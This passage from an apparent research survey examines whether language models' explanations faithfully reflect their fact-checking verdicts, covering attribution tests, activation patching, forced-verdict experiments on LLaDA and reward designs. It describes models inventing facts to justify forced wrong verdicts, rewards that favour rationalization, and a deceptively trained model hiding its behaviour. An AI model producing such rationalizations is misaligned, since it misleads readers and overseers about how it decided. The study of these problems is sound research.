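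One of the methods, LIME, hides random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the effects. The other, layer integrated gradients (LIG), adds up gradients while the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real text. Admoni and colleagues compared the resulting contributions by cosine similarity, as in CC-SHAP, and by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of importance:

Spearman = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / (m(m² − 1))

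Here m is the number of tokens. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, multiplied by 100, for the worst and best of the five explanations and for their mean.

| Method | Comparison | Worst | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Cosine | 7.70 | 8.18 | 8.67 |
| LIME | Spearman | 5.07 | 18.47 | 31.76 |
| LIG | Cosine | 1.36 | 1.67 | 1.98 |
| LIG | Spearman | 33.79 | 41.70 | 49.11 |

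Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation because it separates good explanations from bad ones more clearly, but noise can also produce a wide spread. If five explanations ranked 50 tokens at random, the best and worst Spearman scores would typically differ by about 33 points on this scale, more than the 27 points between LIME's best and worst. The means are above zero, so the rankings are not pure noise, but the spread alone doesn't show that Spearman correlation measures explanation quality.

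LIME and LIG also tend to rank different explanations as the most consistent. They ranked the same one of the five first about 20% of the time, and their top-three overlap was about 0.6. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but random rankings would give the same two figures.

Correct and incorrect answers had nearly the same scores, usually within a point of each other. A high score is therefore not a sign that the verdict is right, nor should it be, since the score measures association.

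One result bears on whether sharing a model helps. Admoni and colleagues trained the Llama models to prefer their higher-scoring explanations, then used a trained model either for both outputs or only to explain the original model's answers. These are the mean Spearman scores with LIME:

| Model and dataset | Original model for both | Trained model explains original's answers | Trained model for both |
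|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECQA | 18.22 | 20.22 | 20.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 12.01 | 15.01 | 14.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ECQA | 22.52 | 22.65 | 24.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 20.72 | 21.53 | 23.16 |

They conclude that shared representations make explanations more consistent. The smaller model's gain of about two points supports this, but using one model or two made almost no difference for the larger model. The comparison also tests only a small difference, since the trained and original models are nearly identical. The gains also depended on the method used in training. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on LIG scores for ECQA, its LIME score rose only from 17.68 to 17.73.

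### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. Most tests change the input and check whether the outputs still fit together, which shows only that the model is self-consistent. The parts of the model that produce the answer and the explanation may not share parameters, and a model trained to deceive could give consistent outputs while hiding its real behaviour. A model could also use the same parameters to produce two outputs that contradict each other. They compare the existing tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect can tell a consistent but false story. A real test of faithfulness would be more like a lie detector, using internal signals that the suspect can't easily control.

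The share of LLaMA 2 7B's e-SNLI explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the faithfulness test. This suggests that the tests measure different things, but it doesn't show that every test fails to measure faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank consider similar contributions a necessary condition for faithfulness. This seems right only as a rough rule. A model needs the word "man" to write "The man can't be asleep", even if that word had no effect on the verdict. A perfectly faithful explanation could therefore score well below 1, and nobody has established how low a score must be to indicate an unfaithful explanation.

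The terminology is unsettled. Admoni and colleagues use "self-consistency", while *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines faithfulness partly as consistency with the behaviour that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects more broadly that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations from language models, partly because outputs vary between runs and one run isn't enough to judge faithfulness.

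Parcalabescu and Frank found that average CC-SHAP scores over 100 examples varied little across three runs. Such averages can be steady even if the scores for individual explanations vary, as the Spearman scores in the larger study did.

### Looking inside the model

One reply to the argument about self-consistency is to measure what happens between input and output. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. They run it on the original input, then on a version with some words replaced so that the answer should change. In the third run, they use the altered input again but restore one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the original run:

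effect of a state = p(output | altered input, state restored) − p(output | altered input)

Repeating this for each token and layer gives one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The Causal Faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two grids. It therefore depends on both which tokens matter and where in the network they have their effect.

They also object that hiding random combinations of words, as Shapley values require, produces broken text unlike anything the model has seen. In a test on ComVE, they replaced an illogical sentence with a logical one that differed in a few words. Shapley values ranked the changed words above the others in only 12% of the altered cases, compared with nearly 95% for activation patching. The concern about broken text is reasonable, but the test is biased towards patching, because patching measures the effect of undoing the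 replacement, and in the earliest layers there is nothing to undo except at the replaced words.

CC-SHAP and Causal Faithfulness often rank models differently. The table shows their scores, in that order, for the chat versions of Gemma 2.

| Model | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.74 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.98 / 0.44 |
| 9B | 0.89 / 0.39 | 0.91 / 0.41 | 0.91 / 0.40 |
| 27B | 0.15 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

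The largest model is the least consistent on every dataset according to CC-SHAP, but according to Causal Faithfulness it is the best on ComVE and close to the best on the other two. The CC-SHAP scores are far higher than those from the original study, where no model averaged more than 0.18 on e-SNLI. The models and set-up were different, but the gap shows that a CC-SHAP score means little outside the experiment that produced it.

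Yeo and colleagues also calculated separate scores for words and layers. For the 9B chat model on e-SNLI, the answer and the explanation overlapped more in the words they depended on (agreement of 0.50) than in the layers they used (0.37). One might expect this if the model processes the same words differently for each output.

Other methods look for concepts instead of words. *NeuroFaith* (2025) scores an explanation by the share of the concepts it mentions that matter inside the model. If two out of three matter, the score is 0.67. This would catch an invented reason but not a missing one, since an explanation could leave out the most important concept and still score 1. Circuit tracing is more detailed and maps how internal features combine to produce an output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that a full trace takes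 a lot of computation for long reasoning, which also makes it impractical for routine use on long fact-checks.

### Tests with a known answer

The disagreements between measures would be easier to resolve if researchers knew which explanations were faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank think no ground truth for faithfulness exists, but Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create one by changing the facts stored in a model.

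One of their tasks is simple fact-checking. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one version of a model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. For the researcher version, the explanation that she is a researcher is faithful and the explanation that she is a lawyer is not. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

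| Task | CC-SHAP, Qwen 2.5 7B | CC-SHAP, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Analogies | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Counting objects | 0.551 | 0.466 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.475 | 0.560 |

CC-SHAP barely beats chance on fact-checking. Its one high score, on analogies, is hard to trust because the changes to the models often failed on that task. The models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other one in fewer than half of the cases. None of the seven measures beat chance on every task with both models. Simulatability scored only 0.013 and 0.077 on fact-checking, largely because it gives yes-or-no results and a tie between two explanations counts as a failure.

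CC-SHAP may still measure what it was built to measure, despite these results. Both explanations about Rihanna probably depend on the same words of the question, "Rihanna" and "singer". They differ in which fact the model combines with those words, and comparing input words can't detect that. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote the explanations themselves in the main experiment, and made their changes by adding the false facts to the prompt. When they used model-generated explanations, most scores were lower.

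*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also starts from a known cause but tests something narrower. It adds a misleading feature to the input, confirms that the feature changes the model's answer, and then checks whether the feature also influences the internal computation of the explanation, whether or not the text mentions it. In the jogging example, "sleeping" would influence both the verdict and the explanation, even though a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that this one word had decided the verdict.

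## Forcing one output and watching the other

A verdict and an explanation can agree because one influenced the other or because both came from the same reading of the input. The finished outputs look the same either way. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can fix one output by hand and let the model produce the other. If the researcher picks the verdict, nothing in the claim or the evidence caused that choice, so any resulting change in the explanation must come from the verdict. For an input x, the verdict's influence is

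influence = p(explanation argues for "refuted" | x, "refuted" forced) − p(explanation argues for "refuted" | x, "supported" forced)

This difference is 0 if the explanation does not depend on the verdict and 1 if it always changes to match it. The same subtraction also works with the explanation fixed and the verdict left free.

With a model that writes from left to right, researchers can force only the first output and watch its effect on the second. Devasier used LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model, which allows them to force either one and watch the other. Such a model starts with a row of blank positions, called masks. At each step, the network predicts a token for every blank, using the prompt and the tokens already filled in on both sides. The program keeps the most probable prediction and repeats the process until no blanks remain. The first token it fills in may therefore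 be a verdict at the end of the text.

The test used 500 development claims from AVeriTeC and supplied the evidence for each. LLaDA had to answer "True" (supported) or "False" (refuted) and had 64 tokens for the whole reply, which left about 48 for the explanation. Devasier prompted LLaDA for the two outputs and did not train it on pairs of verdicts and explanations, so the results show how one output can influence the other but not what joint training adds. Judging by the accuracy figures for each label, about 71% of the claims were refuted, so a program that always answered "False" would score about 71%.

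### The verdict settles early

LLaDA got 86.2% of verdicts right when prompted to give the verdict first and 89.0% when prompted to give the explanation first. Its verdict settled within the first few steps, well before the explanation was complete, even when the explanation came first in the text.

Devasier then kept the verdict blank until LLaDA had filled in a certain share of the other tokens.

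| Share filled in before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 |
| 25% | 86.6 |
| 50% | 79.2 |
| 75% | 73.8 |
| 90% | 71.9 |

The first 25% made no difference, probably because the first 10 to 16 tokens were mostly JSON formatting. At 90%, LLaDA did about as well as a program that always answers "False". Its preferred verdict was often right at first but changed as the explanation grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift, in which mistakes in the explanation gradually outweigh a correct first assessment.

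Delaying a verdict can sometimes improve accuracy. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, gave the same LLaDA model 640 school maths problems with four options each, and kept the answer blank until about halfway through. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0%. For another diffusion model, Dream-7B, it rose from 55.3% to 69.7%. In a control that Devasier's study lacks, they instead delayed a word of the reasoning that the model would have filled in at about the same time as the answer. This barely helped, so the benefit came from delaying the answer in particular.

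The difference between the tasks may explain the opposite results. Working through a maths problem produces numbers that the answer depends on, while a 48-token explanation of a claim mostly restates evidence already in the prompt. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that LLaDA filled in the answer to a simple addition after about 10 steps, but needed about 200 for a formula with nested operations. A true-or-false verdict with the evidence supplied is probably closer to the simple addition. Yeom and colleagues point out that the model processes the whole question at every step, so an early verdict need not be a guess.

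### Changing only the order

Left-to-right models can't fix a verdict before generating the text that precedes it, so field order should matter more for them than for diffusion models such as LLaDA. Yu and colleagues found this on maths, where Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it had to answer before reasoning, while LLaDA lost at most 14%.

On AVeriTeC, however, the order made little difference to the scores given earlier for Devasier's two left-to-right baselines. One of them, LLaMA 3.1, did about as well in either order as it would have by always answering "False", so its scores are little evidence of whether explaining first helps a model that can do the task.

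Writing the explanation first can also make verdicts worse. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that picks one of several statements about an image. Its error score fell when the model gave its answer before its reasons, from 0.092 to 0.050 with 7 billion parameters and from 0.142 to 0.082 with 3 billion. The suggested reason, which resembles refinement drift, is that writing about a wrong option first can influence the model's choice. In a related test, some replies ran out of space before giving an answer, but excluding them hardly changed the error score.

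Average accuracy can hide the effect of whether a model gives its answer or its explanation first. Liang and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-VL, without fine-tuning, which of two images matched a caption. With the answer first, it was right 42.5% of the time when the first image was correct and 82.5% when the second was. With the explanation first, the figures were 71.5% and 55.5%. The averages, 62.5% and 63.5%, are almost the same, although the order changed about three in ten of the answers.

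### Forcing a wrong verdict

In the next test, Devasier inserted the wrong verdict and let LLaDA fill in the explanation around it. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then classified the explanations. In 44% of cases, the explanation contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or some other error (6%).

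One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence mentioned her confirmation but gave no date. To justify the verdict "False", LLaDA generated an explanation that the date was wrong and that she was confirmed on September 26. Another claim was that Jammu and Kashmir had been removed from a United Nations list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, it had never been on the Security Council's agenda, and the explanation for the verdict "True" cited this as proof of its removal.

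Left-to-right models make similar errors when researchers alter their internal state to favour a wrong answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On most tasks, they could predict a model's final answer from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning. They then altered that state during generation to favour the opposite answer. Sometimes the models supported that answer with a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning was true but did not support the answer.

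These results show that rewarding agreement can favor more misleading explanations. If a wrong verdict appears next to an explanation that supports the right one, the reader has a reason to distrust the verdict. A reader of the Barrett explanation has no such warning and might also come to believe a false date, yet a metric that rewards agreement would score that explanation higher. If LLaDA's explanations had supported every forced verdict, its agreement score in this test would have risen from about 56% to 100%, and the explanations would have been more misleading. When the verdict is right, a mismatched explanation is the more misleading one because it supports something false. This is another reason to score agreement separately for correct and incorrect verdicts.

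The test does not show how strongly the verdict influences the explanation, because Devasier forced only wrong verdicts. If 95% of explanations supported the correct verdict when it was forced, the influence would be 0.95 − 0.44 = 0.51, but nobody has measured the first number. Also, LLaDA would not have produced most of the forced verdicts itself. Its explanations might support its own wrong verdicts more often, since whatever caused the error in the verdict could also cause one in the explanation.

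### Fixing the explanation

Devasier also ran the test in the other direction, giving LLaDA the explanations it had written for wrong verdicts and having it fill in only the verdict. To keep the text from giving away the label, Devasier masked words such as "true", "refuted" and "unsupported". LLaDA got 57.3% of verdicts right with these explanations and 97.1% with AVeriTeC's human-written ones. This shows that the verdict depends on the explanation when the explanation is already there.

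It's less clear how often bad explanations misled the model. Devasier does not mention removing the 44% of explanations that argued for the correct verdict. If they were still included, a model that followed every explanation would be right about 44% of the time, while one that ignored them all would presumably score close to its usual 86% to 89%. In that case, the model's score of 57.3% is closer to what it would get by following every explanation.

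Accuracy was only 17.2% on supported claims, compared with 73.4% on refuted ones. Devasier attributes this gap to wording. Explanations that refute a claim still contain words like "hoax" after masking, but those that support one lose most of their clues, and LLaDA then tends to predict "False". As evidence, Devasier reports that LLaDA followed explanations for "supported" just 26.6% of the time. But 26.6 is exactly 100 minus 73.4, so this figure seems to count every explanation written for a forced "True" as supporting "True". Many of them probably supported "False", and LLaDA may have been following them. Words like "hoax" that remained after masking could also have helped LLaDA reach 97.1% with the human explanations.

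The verdict depends heavily on the explanation when the explanation is fixed first, but in an ordinary run LLaDA chooses its verdict before most of the explanation exists. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation accurately describes how the model decided. An explanation written after the answer can have explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness. Fixing the explanation tests only for causal faithfulness.

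Cox and colleagues found a similar contrast in left-to-right models, which can be misled by reasoning they don't need. Replacing a model's reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of its answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed answers more often, and on questions about anachronisms it changed over half of every model's answers.

Devasier's results come from one model and single runs. LLaDA's procedure involves no randomness, so repeating a run would give the same results, but a different prompt might change them. The task had only two labels, without one for "not enough information", and the model did not have to find its own evidence. The split between 44% and 56% is the least certain result because it depends on another model's judgement. The effect of the delay and the gap between 57.3% and 97.1% are easier to trust because a program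 can score them by comparing verdicts with the dataset's labels.

### Editing the reasoning of other verifiers

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) also used AVeriTeC, but with left-to-right models and more rigid explanations. Their models answered a list of yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gave a verdict. A fixed rule determines the verdict from the answers, so when the researchers changed some answers, they knew what the new verdict should be.

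They report that, on average, the verdict followed from the model's own answers about 72% of the time before the edit, but both before and after it only about 49% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 72% to 31%. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, which the averages appear to leave out, it fell from 45% to 10%. Agreement between finished outputs therefore overstated how far the verdict depended on the answers. The models averaged 82% accuracy when they gave only a verdict, so they mostly didn't need the questions.

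If an edit makes an answer false, a model that ignores the edit and sticks to the evidence gives the better verdict, as in LLaDA's 44%. But people use such lists partly so that an expert can correct an answer and change the outcome, and a model that ignores the correction is useless for that purpose.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) started a model's reasoning with a flawed passage and let the model continue. One of its seven tasks was checking claims against tables from scientific papers. A model passed if the flaw changed the position taken in its reasoning or its answer, and if its outputs were coherent both with and without the flaw. An output was coherent if its reasoning and answer took the same position or if it explained the change in position. On the table claims, the pass rate averaged 57.9% across twelve models, from 22.6% for gpt-oss-20b to 89.8% for Qwen3-32B.

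Across all seven tasks, most failures came from incoherent outputs after the researchers planted the flaw. For example, some models gave an answer that their reasoning did not support, without acknowledging the mismatch. But a model that openly rejected the flaw would also fail, because its position had not changed. Like an agreement score, this measure can penalise the response a reader would want.

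None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a model on explanations and labels together. Ananthula and Kumarappan come closer by training a very small model on artificial examples, each with an explanation followed by a label. The model learned to give the right label every time. When they replaced its internal representation of an explanation with one from another example, the label changed in only 31% of cases. Training with an extra loss that tied this representation to the label raised the figure to between 73% and 89%. In this artificial setting, ordinary joint training produced perfect labels that mostly did not depend on the explanations before them.

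## Ways to tie the explanation to the verdict

Ananthula and Kumarappan added a loss to tie the verdict more closely to its explanation. Other researchers have tried changing the model's input, its training data, the behaviour that training rewards, the model's structure, or how the system handles a reply that contradicts itself.

Any of these changes can raise agreement between the verdict and the explanation, either by leading the model to base both on the same reasons or only by making it better at writing a reason for whatever verdict it gives.

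### Adding facts to the input

Jang and colleagues noticed that the contradictory explanations their search found usually went against common sense, as in "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." Their remedy, KNOW, adds everyday facts to the input. A program picks out the things mentioned in the fixed part of the input, such as the premise, and looks up every ConceptNet fact about each one. It then scores each fact:

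score of fact j = wⱼ × N / Nᵣ

Here wⱼ is the weight ConceptNet gives the fact, and Nᵣ is the number of retrieved facts that use the same relation, such as "is a". N is the same for all facts about one thing, so it does not affect their ranking. The program turns the highest-scoring fact for each thing into a phrase and adds that phrase to the input.

The formula gives higher scores to rare relations. Suppose a word has eight "is a" facts with a weight of 2 and a single "manner of" fact with a weight of 1. Each "is a" fact scores 0.25N and the "manner of" fact scores N, so the program picks the "manner of" fact. This may be why, for the premise about a man riding a dirt bike in the desert, the program added the useful fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle but also the fact that "desert" is a manner of leaving, which concerns the verb. With these facts, WT5 labelled both hypotheses about the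 motorbike as entailment and gave the same correct explanation for both.

The table shows how often eKnowIA, the same search, found contradictions with and without KNOW.

| Model and dataset | Success rate, original | Success rate, KNOW | Hit rate, original | Hit rate, KNOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13 | 2.42 | 2.27 | 1.99 |
| WT5, e-SNLI | 12.88 | 11.45 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
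| WT5, CoS-E | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The improvement is small for WT5, the joint model. The search still found contradictions for about 1,125 of the 9,824 e-SNLI test items, down from about 1,265. Jang and colleagues mark the drop in success rate as statistically significant for NILE but not for WT5. On CoS-E, WT5 improved by one question.

Jang and colleagues also report that KNOW defended 58% of the attacked examples and that, on average, 20% of the remaining inconsistent examples were new. KNOW looks more effective in these figures than in the table. If they held for WT5 on e-SNLI, 42 of every 100 attacked examples would remain inconsistent and about 10 others would become inconsistent, lowering the success rate to about 6.8%. The actual rate was 11.45%, so for this model KNOW presumably either defended far fewer examples or introduced far more inconsistent ones. An example also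 counts as "defended" if the search no longer finds a contradiction, even though one may still exist.

KNOW addresses contradictions across inputs but does not directly connect an explanation to its verdict. People rated WT5's explanations slightly higher with KNOW than without it (0.80 against 0.76), while the model's accuracy hardly changed (90.9% against 90.6%). The added facts could therefore have improved the explanations without playing any part in the verdicts. KNOW also poses a problem for fact-checking, because a verdict that depends on an added fact no longer rests on the evidence alone.

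### Losses for faithfulness, stability and confidence

A more direct approach is to change what training measures. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, trained a model that selects sentences from a document as its explanation. Unlike their 2020 model, it multiplies its label probabilities by the sentences' importance scores, so the selection feeds into the verdict. The basic loss still adds an error for the label to an error for the sentences. The researchers then added up to three further terms:

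faithfulness reward = verdicts kept with only the selected sentences − verdicts kept with only the other sentences − |share selected − λ|

data consistency loss = |sentence scores − sentence scores after masking random words|

confidence loss = |confidence in the verdict − confidence predicted from the sentence scores|

The faithfulness reward is highest when the selected sentences are enough to reproduce the verdict and the rest of the document is not. Its last part discourages the model from selecting a share of sentences far above or below a chosen value, λ. The data consistency loss penalises the model if its explanation changes when a few words are removed from the input. The confidence loss uses a small layer that predicts the model's confidence in its verdict from the highest, lowest and average sentence scores and their spread.

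One FEVER claim was that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. The basic model correctly chose "refute" but selected a sentence that identifies Deutch only as an American actress. With the faithfulness reward, the model selected the sentence that names her role in the film.

The next table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the model saw only part of the document, without and with the faithfulness reward. MultiRC contains questions about short texts, and Movies contains film reviews.

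| Sentences the model could see | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the selected ones | 85.1 → 97.4 | 81.7 → 82.3 | 94.8 → 96.6 |
| Only the others | 85.1 → 83.6 | 69.2 → 67.0 | 92.2 → 91.3 |

The rise to 97.4% on FEVER is only weak evidence that the verdicts depend on the explanations. Even after this training, the model reached the same verdict on 83.6% of claims without the sentences it had offered as its explanation (second row). This is partly because FEVER documents often contain more than one sentence that settles the claim, and partly because the model can often do without the document. Given only the claim, the basic model still got 75.7% of verdicts right, compared with 89.4% when it also saw the whole document. A verdict based on the claim's wording will stay the same whichever sentences remain, so it can pass the first test without depending on the explanation.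 The faithfulness reward reduced claim-only accuracy slightly, to 73.9%.

The reward also lowered the share of FEVER claims with both a correct verdict and a complete set of evidence sentences, from 80.1% to 75.4%. The data consistency loss raised this share slightly, to 80.8%. With this loss, masking changed the sentence scores by 2.56 on average, instead of 3.68. However, masking random words tests only near-copies of the same input, so it would not reveal a model that relies on one reading of the evidence for one claim and on the opposite reading for another.

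On FEVER, the confidence loss halved the gap between the model's confidence in its verdict and in its explanation, from 0.10 to 0.05. Training can close this gap by changing either the verdict or the explanation. For one film review, the model selected the same admiring sentence with and without this loss, but adding the loss changed its verdict from negative to positive, the correct label. The model was 99% confident in both verdicts. The loss would be just as low if the sentence scores had changed to match a wrong verdict, so it is the loss term that could most easily produce rationalizations.

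### Training on related questions

Explanation-consistency finetuning changes the training examples and leaves the loss alone. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, built the examples in three steps:

1. They start with a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly".
2. GPT-4 writes related questions that the explanation should settle, such as "Can penguins fly?"
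3. Claude 2 answers them in line with the first explanation: "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".

They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B on the results. The penguin example shows that this method can train a model to be consistent but wrong, because its answers continue to match its explanation when it should instead drop the false generalisation.

The consistency score is the percentage of the model's answers to related questions that a simulator predicts correctly from an explanation. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 66.7 to 73.3 on the four datasets used for training, and from 76.1 to 79.4 on seven other datasets. Average accuracy also rose by two to three points, but it fell on three of the seven other datasets. GPT-4 wrote the related questions for both training and testing, which may have favoured the fine-tuned model.

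Rationalizations can't raise this score as easily as they can raise label–explanation agreement, because an explanation has to fit the model's answers to related questions. In one example, the model was asked whether *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*. It gave nearly the same explanation before and after fine-tuning, citing the release years 2015 and 2014. But its consistency on related questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because its answers now followed from those dates.

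However, some of the benefit may come from knowledge encoded in GPT-4 and Claude 2. When LLaMA generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency rose by only 4.4% in relative terms and accuracy fell by 5.4%. On the new datasets, the main method improved consistency by about 6% in relative terms when the original answer was correct, but by only about 1% when it was wrong, which is when inconsistency does the most harm.

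### Rewarding agreement

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved from training on fixed examples to training with rewards. The model writes several explanations, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) measures how strongly an explanation supports the model's prediction. The measure extends the weight of evidence, which is positive if an observation is more probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less probable. By this measure, over 62% of explanations from large language models were not consistent with the prediction. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected text, improved consistency. But a model can write a more supportive explanation without changing how it reached the prediction, so this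 training could reward better rationalizations. Consistency is therefore necessary for a faithful explanation but does not guarantee one.

Admoni and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama models to prefer explanations that depend on the same input words as the answer. An explanation can't score well on this measure just by sounding more supportive. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, DPO with both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring explanations raised the mean Spearman score by about two points, while ordinary fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring ones lowered it from 18.2 to 10.7.

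The gains carried over to two other question sets, where the tuned Llama models improved by roughly 10% to 14% in relative terms when they produced both outputs, with little change in accuracy. The gains did not carry over well to another model family. Admoni and colleagues say the trend holds for Qwen 2.5 7B, but the worst of its five explanations improved only from 10.83 to 10.87. Readers would not notice the improvements, since annotators rated explanations from the original and tuned models almost equally plausible, at 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3.

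The most explicit reward for agreement comes from a neighbouring task, deciding whether an image, video or text is real or AI-generated. Niu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *IVT-Guard*, remove the verdict from each response and have a small language model infer it from the reasoning alone. The total reward is

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format + 0.2 × consistency

The table shows the possible totals for a correctly formatted response whose reasoning points clearly to one side.

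| Reasoning supports | Verdict | Consistency | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Right | 1 | 1.2 |
| Wrong answer | Right | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Right answer | Wrong | −1 | −0.1 |
| Wrong answer | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 |

This is more careful than rewarding every match, because a response that is wrong throughout gets no reward for consistency. But the bottom two rows still give the model an incentive to rationalize. When its verdict is wrong, it gets a higher reward for arguing for that verdict than for giving reasoning that would alert the reader to the error. The judge also isn't given the image or video, so it can't check whether a flaw described in the reasoning is there.

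When the consistency term was added to the same training, accuracy on material from unfamiliar sources rose from 92.0% to 93.5% for images, from 81.9% to 82.8% for videos and from 97.9% to 98.0% for text. The comparison measures only accuracy, not how much more often the reasoning supported the verdict.

Fact-checking models have more often received rewards for citing the right evidence. *Veri-R1* (2025) scores the cited passages by their overlap with those that annotators chose:

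evidence reward = passages in both sets / passages in either set

If annotators chose two passages and the model cites both plus a third, the reward is 2/3. A "support" or "refute" label earns its full reward only if the model also cites the annotators' evidence, which guards against lucky guesses. *OpenFC* (2026) rewards the verdict and sparing use of search tools, although the paper points out that a reward for the verdict alone gives equal credit to very different investigations that reach the same answer.

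A reward for evidence ties the verdict to the explanation indirectly, since two outputs based on the same passages should normally agree. *EvidenceRL* (2026) reports that, on a diagnosis task, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's predictions that were both correct and supported by evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, compared with 37.9% for a version of DPO that preferred well-supported answers. Rewarding correctness and support together discourages well-argued mistakes, although a model could still choose its verdict first and then look for a citation to support it.

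Formal proofs allow a stricter test. In *VeriLogic* (2026), a model solves logic problems, and its verdict that a conclusion follows counts as consistent only if a proof checker has accepted its proof. An accepted proof contradicts the verdict that the conclusion doesn't follow. The paper notes that these checks do not verify every step of the reasoning in ordinary language. Also, few claims that journalists check can be put into formal logic.

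*Self-CTRL* (2026) is closer to explanation-consistency finetuning. It rewards a model when its explanation predicts what it does on other inputs, so an explanation written only to fit one verdict would be of little use. Training can change either the explanation or the behaviour to improve the match. After training on the explanations, models stated rules that better predicted which requests they would refuse.

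### One explanation for every label

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) changes the structure of the model instead. Like Wiegreffe and colleagues, Kumar and Talukdar argue that the first network of an explain-then-predict pipeline implicitly predicts a label. They add that the wording of its explanation may reveal this label to the second network. NILE has three generators, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutral, and each is trained only on explanations for its own label. All three generate an explanation for every sentence pair, and a further network uses the sentences and the explanations to pick the best-supported label.

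This network could still reach a verdict without using the content of the explanations. One variant, which took all three explanations as a single text, had an accuracy of 91.7% with them and 91.2% without them. Kumar and Talukdar therefore also had the network score each explanation separately, so that it could not tell the labels apart if the explanations were missing. But even this version could recognise that a sentence was phrased like an entailment explanation, then check whether the premise entails the hypothesis without using the explanation's content.

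To block the shortcut, the network was trained to give low scores to explanations of the right type taken from other sentence pairs. It was then tested by swapping every explanation for a random one written for the same label.

| Training | Accuracy, own explanations | Accuracy, swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Without mismatched examples | 91.6 | 88.1 |
| With mismatched examples | 91.3 | 35.3 |

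Without the extra examples, the predicted label barely depended on the content of the explanations, even though the architecture forced the network to process them. With the examples, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing after the swap, which is good evidence that the content now affects the verdict. Accuracy on SNLI's test set was only slightly lower, at 90.7% compared with 91.5% for a model that predicted the label without any explanations. On sentence pairs from a different dataset, MNLI, the gap grew to about six points.

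The swap is an easy test, though, and it closely resembles the training. An explanation from another pair will often mention different people and objects, so the network could reject it because of those words alone. The test does not show whether the network would reject a false explanation that mentions the right people and objects, such as "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."

NILE's design nearly guarantees that the verdict and explanation agree, but it also produces rationalizations. For every input, at least two of its generators must produce an explanation for a wrong label. Given the premise "A man is jogging" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", one generator has to produce a reason why a jogging man is asleep. If the final network picks a wrong label, the user sees an explanation generated to support it. Unlike a model that explains its verdict afterwards, NILE uses this explanation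 and two competing ones to reach the verdict.

### Rejecting verdicts that the reply does not support

A developer who can't retrain the model can still check its replies. The fact-checking system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested in November 2026 accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the rest of the reply bears it out. Otherwise it returns "not enough information". A program applies four rules:

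- Stance: the model must have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
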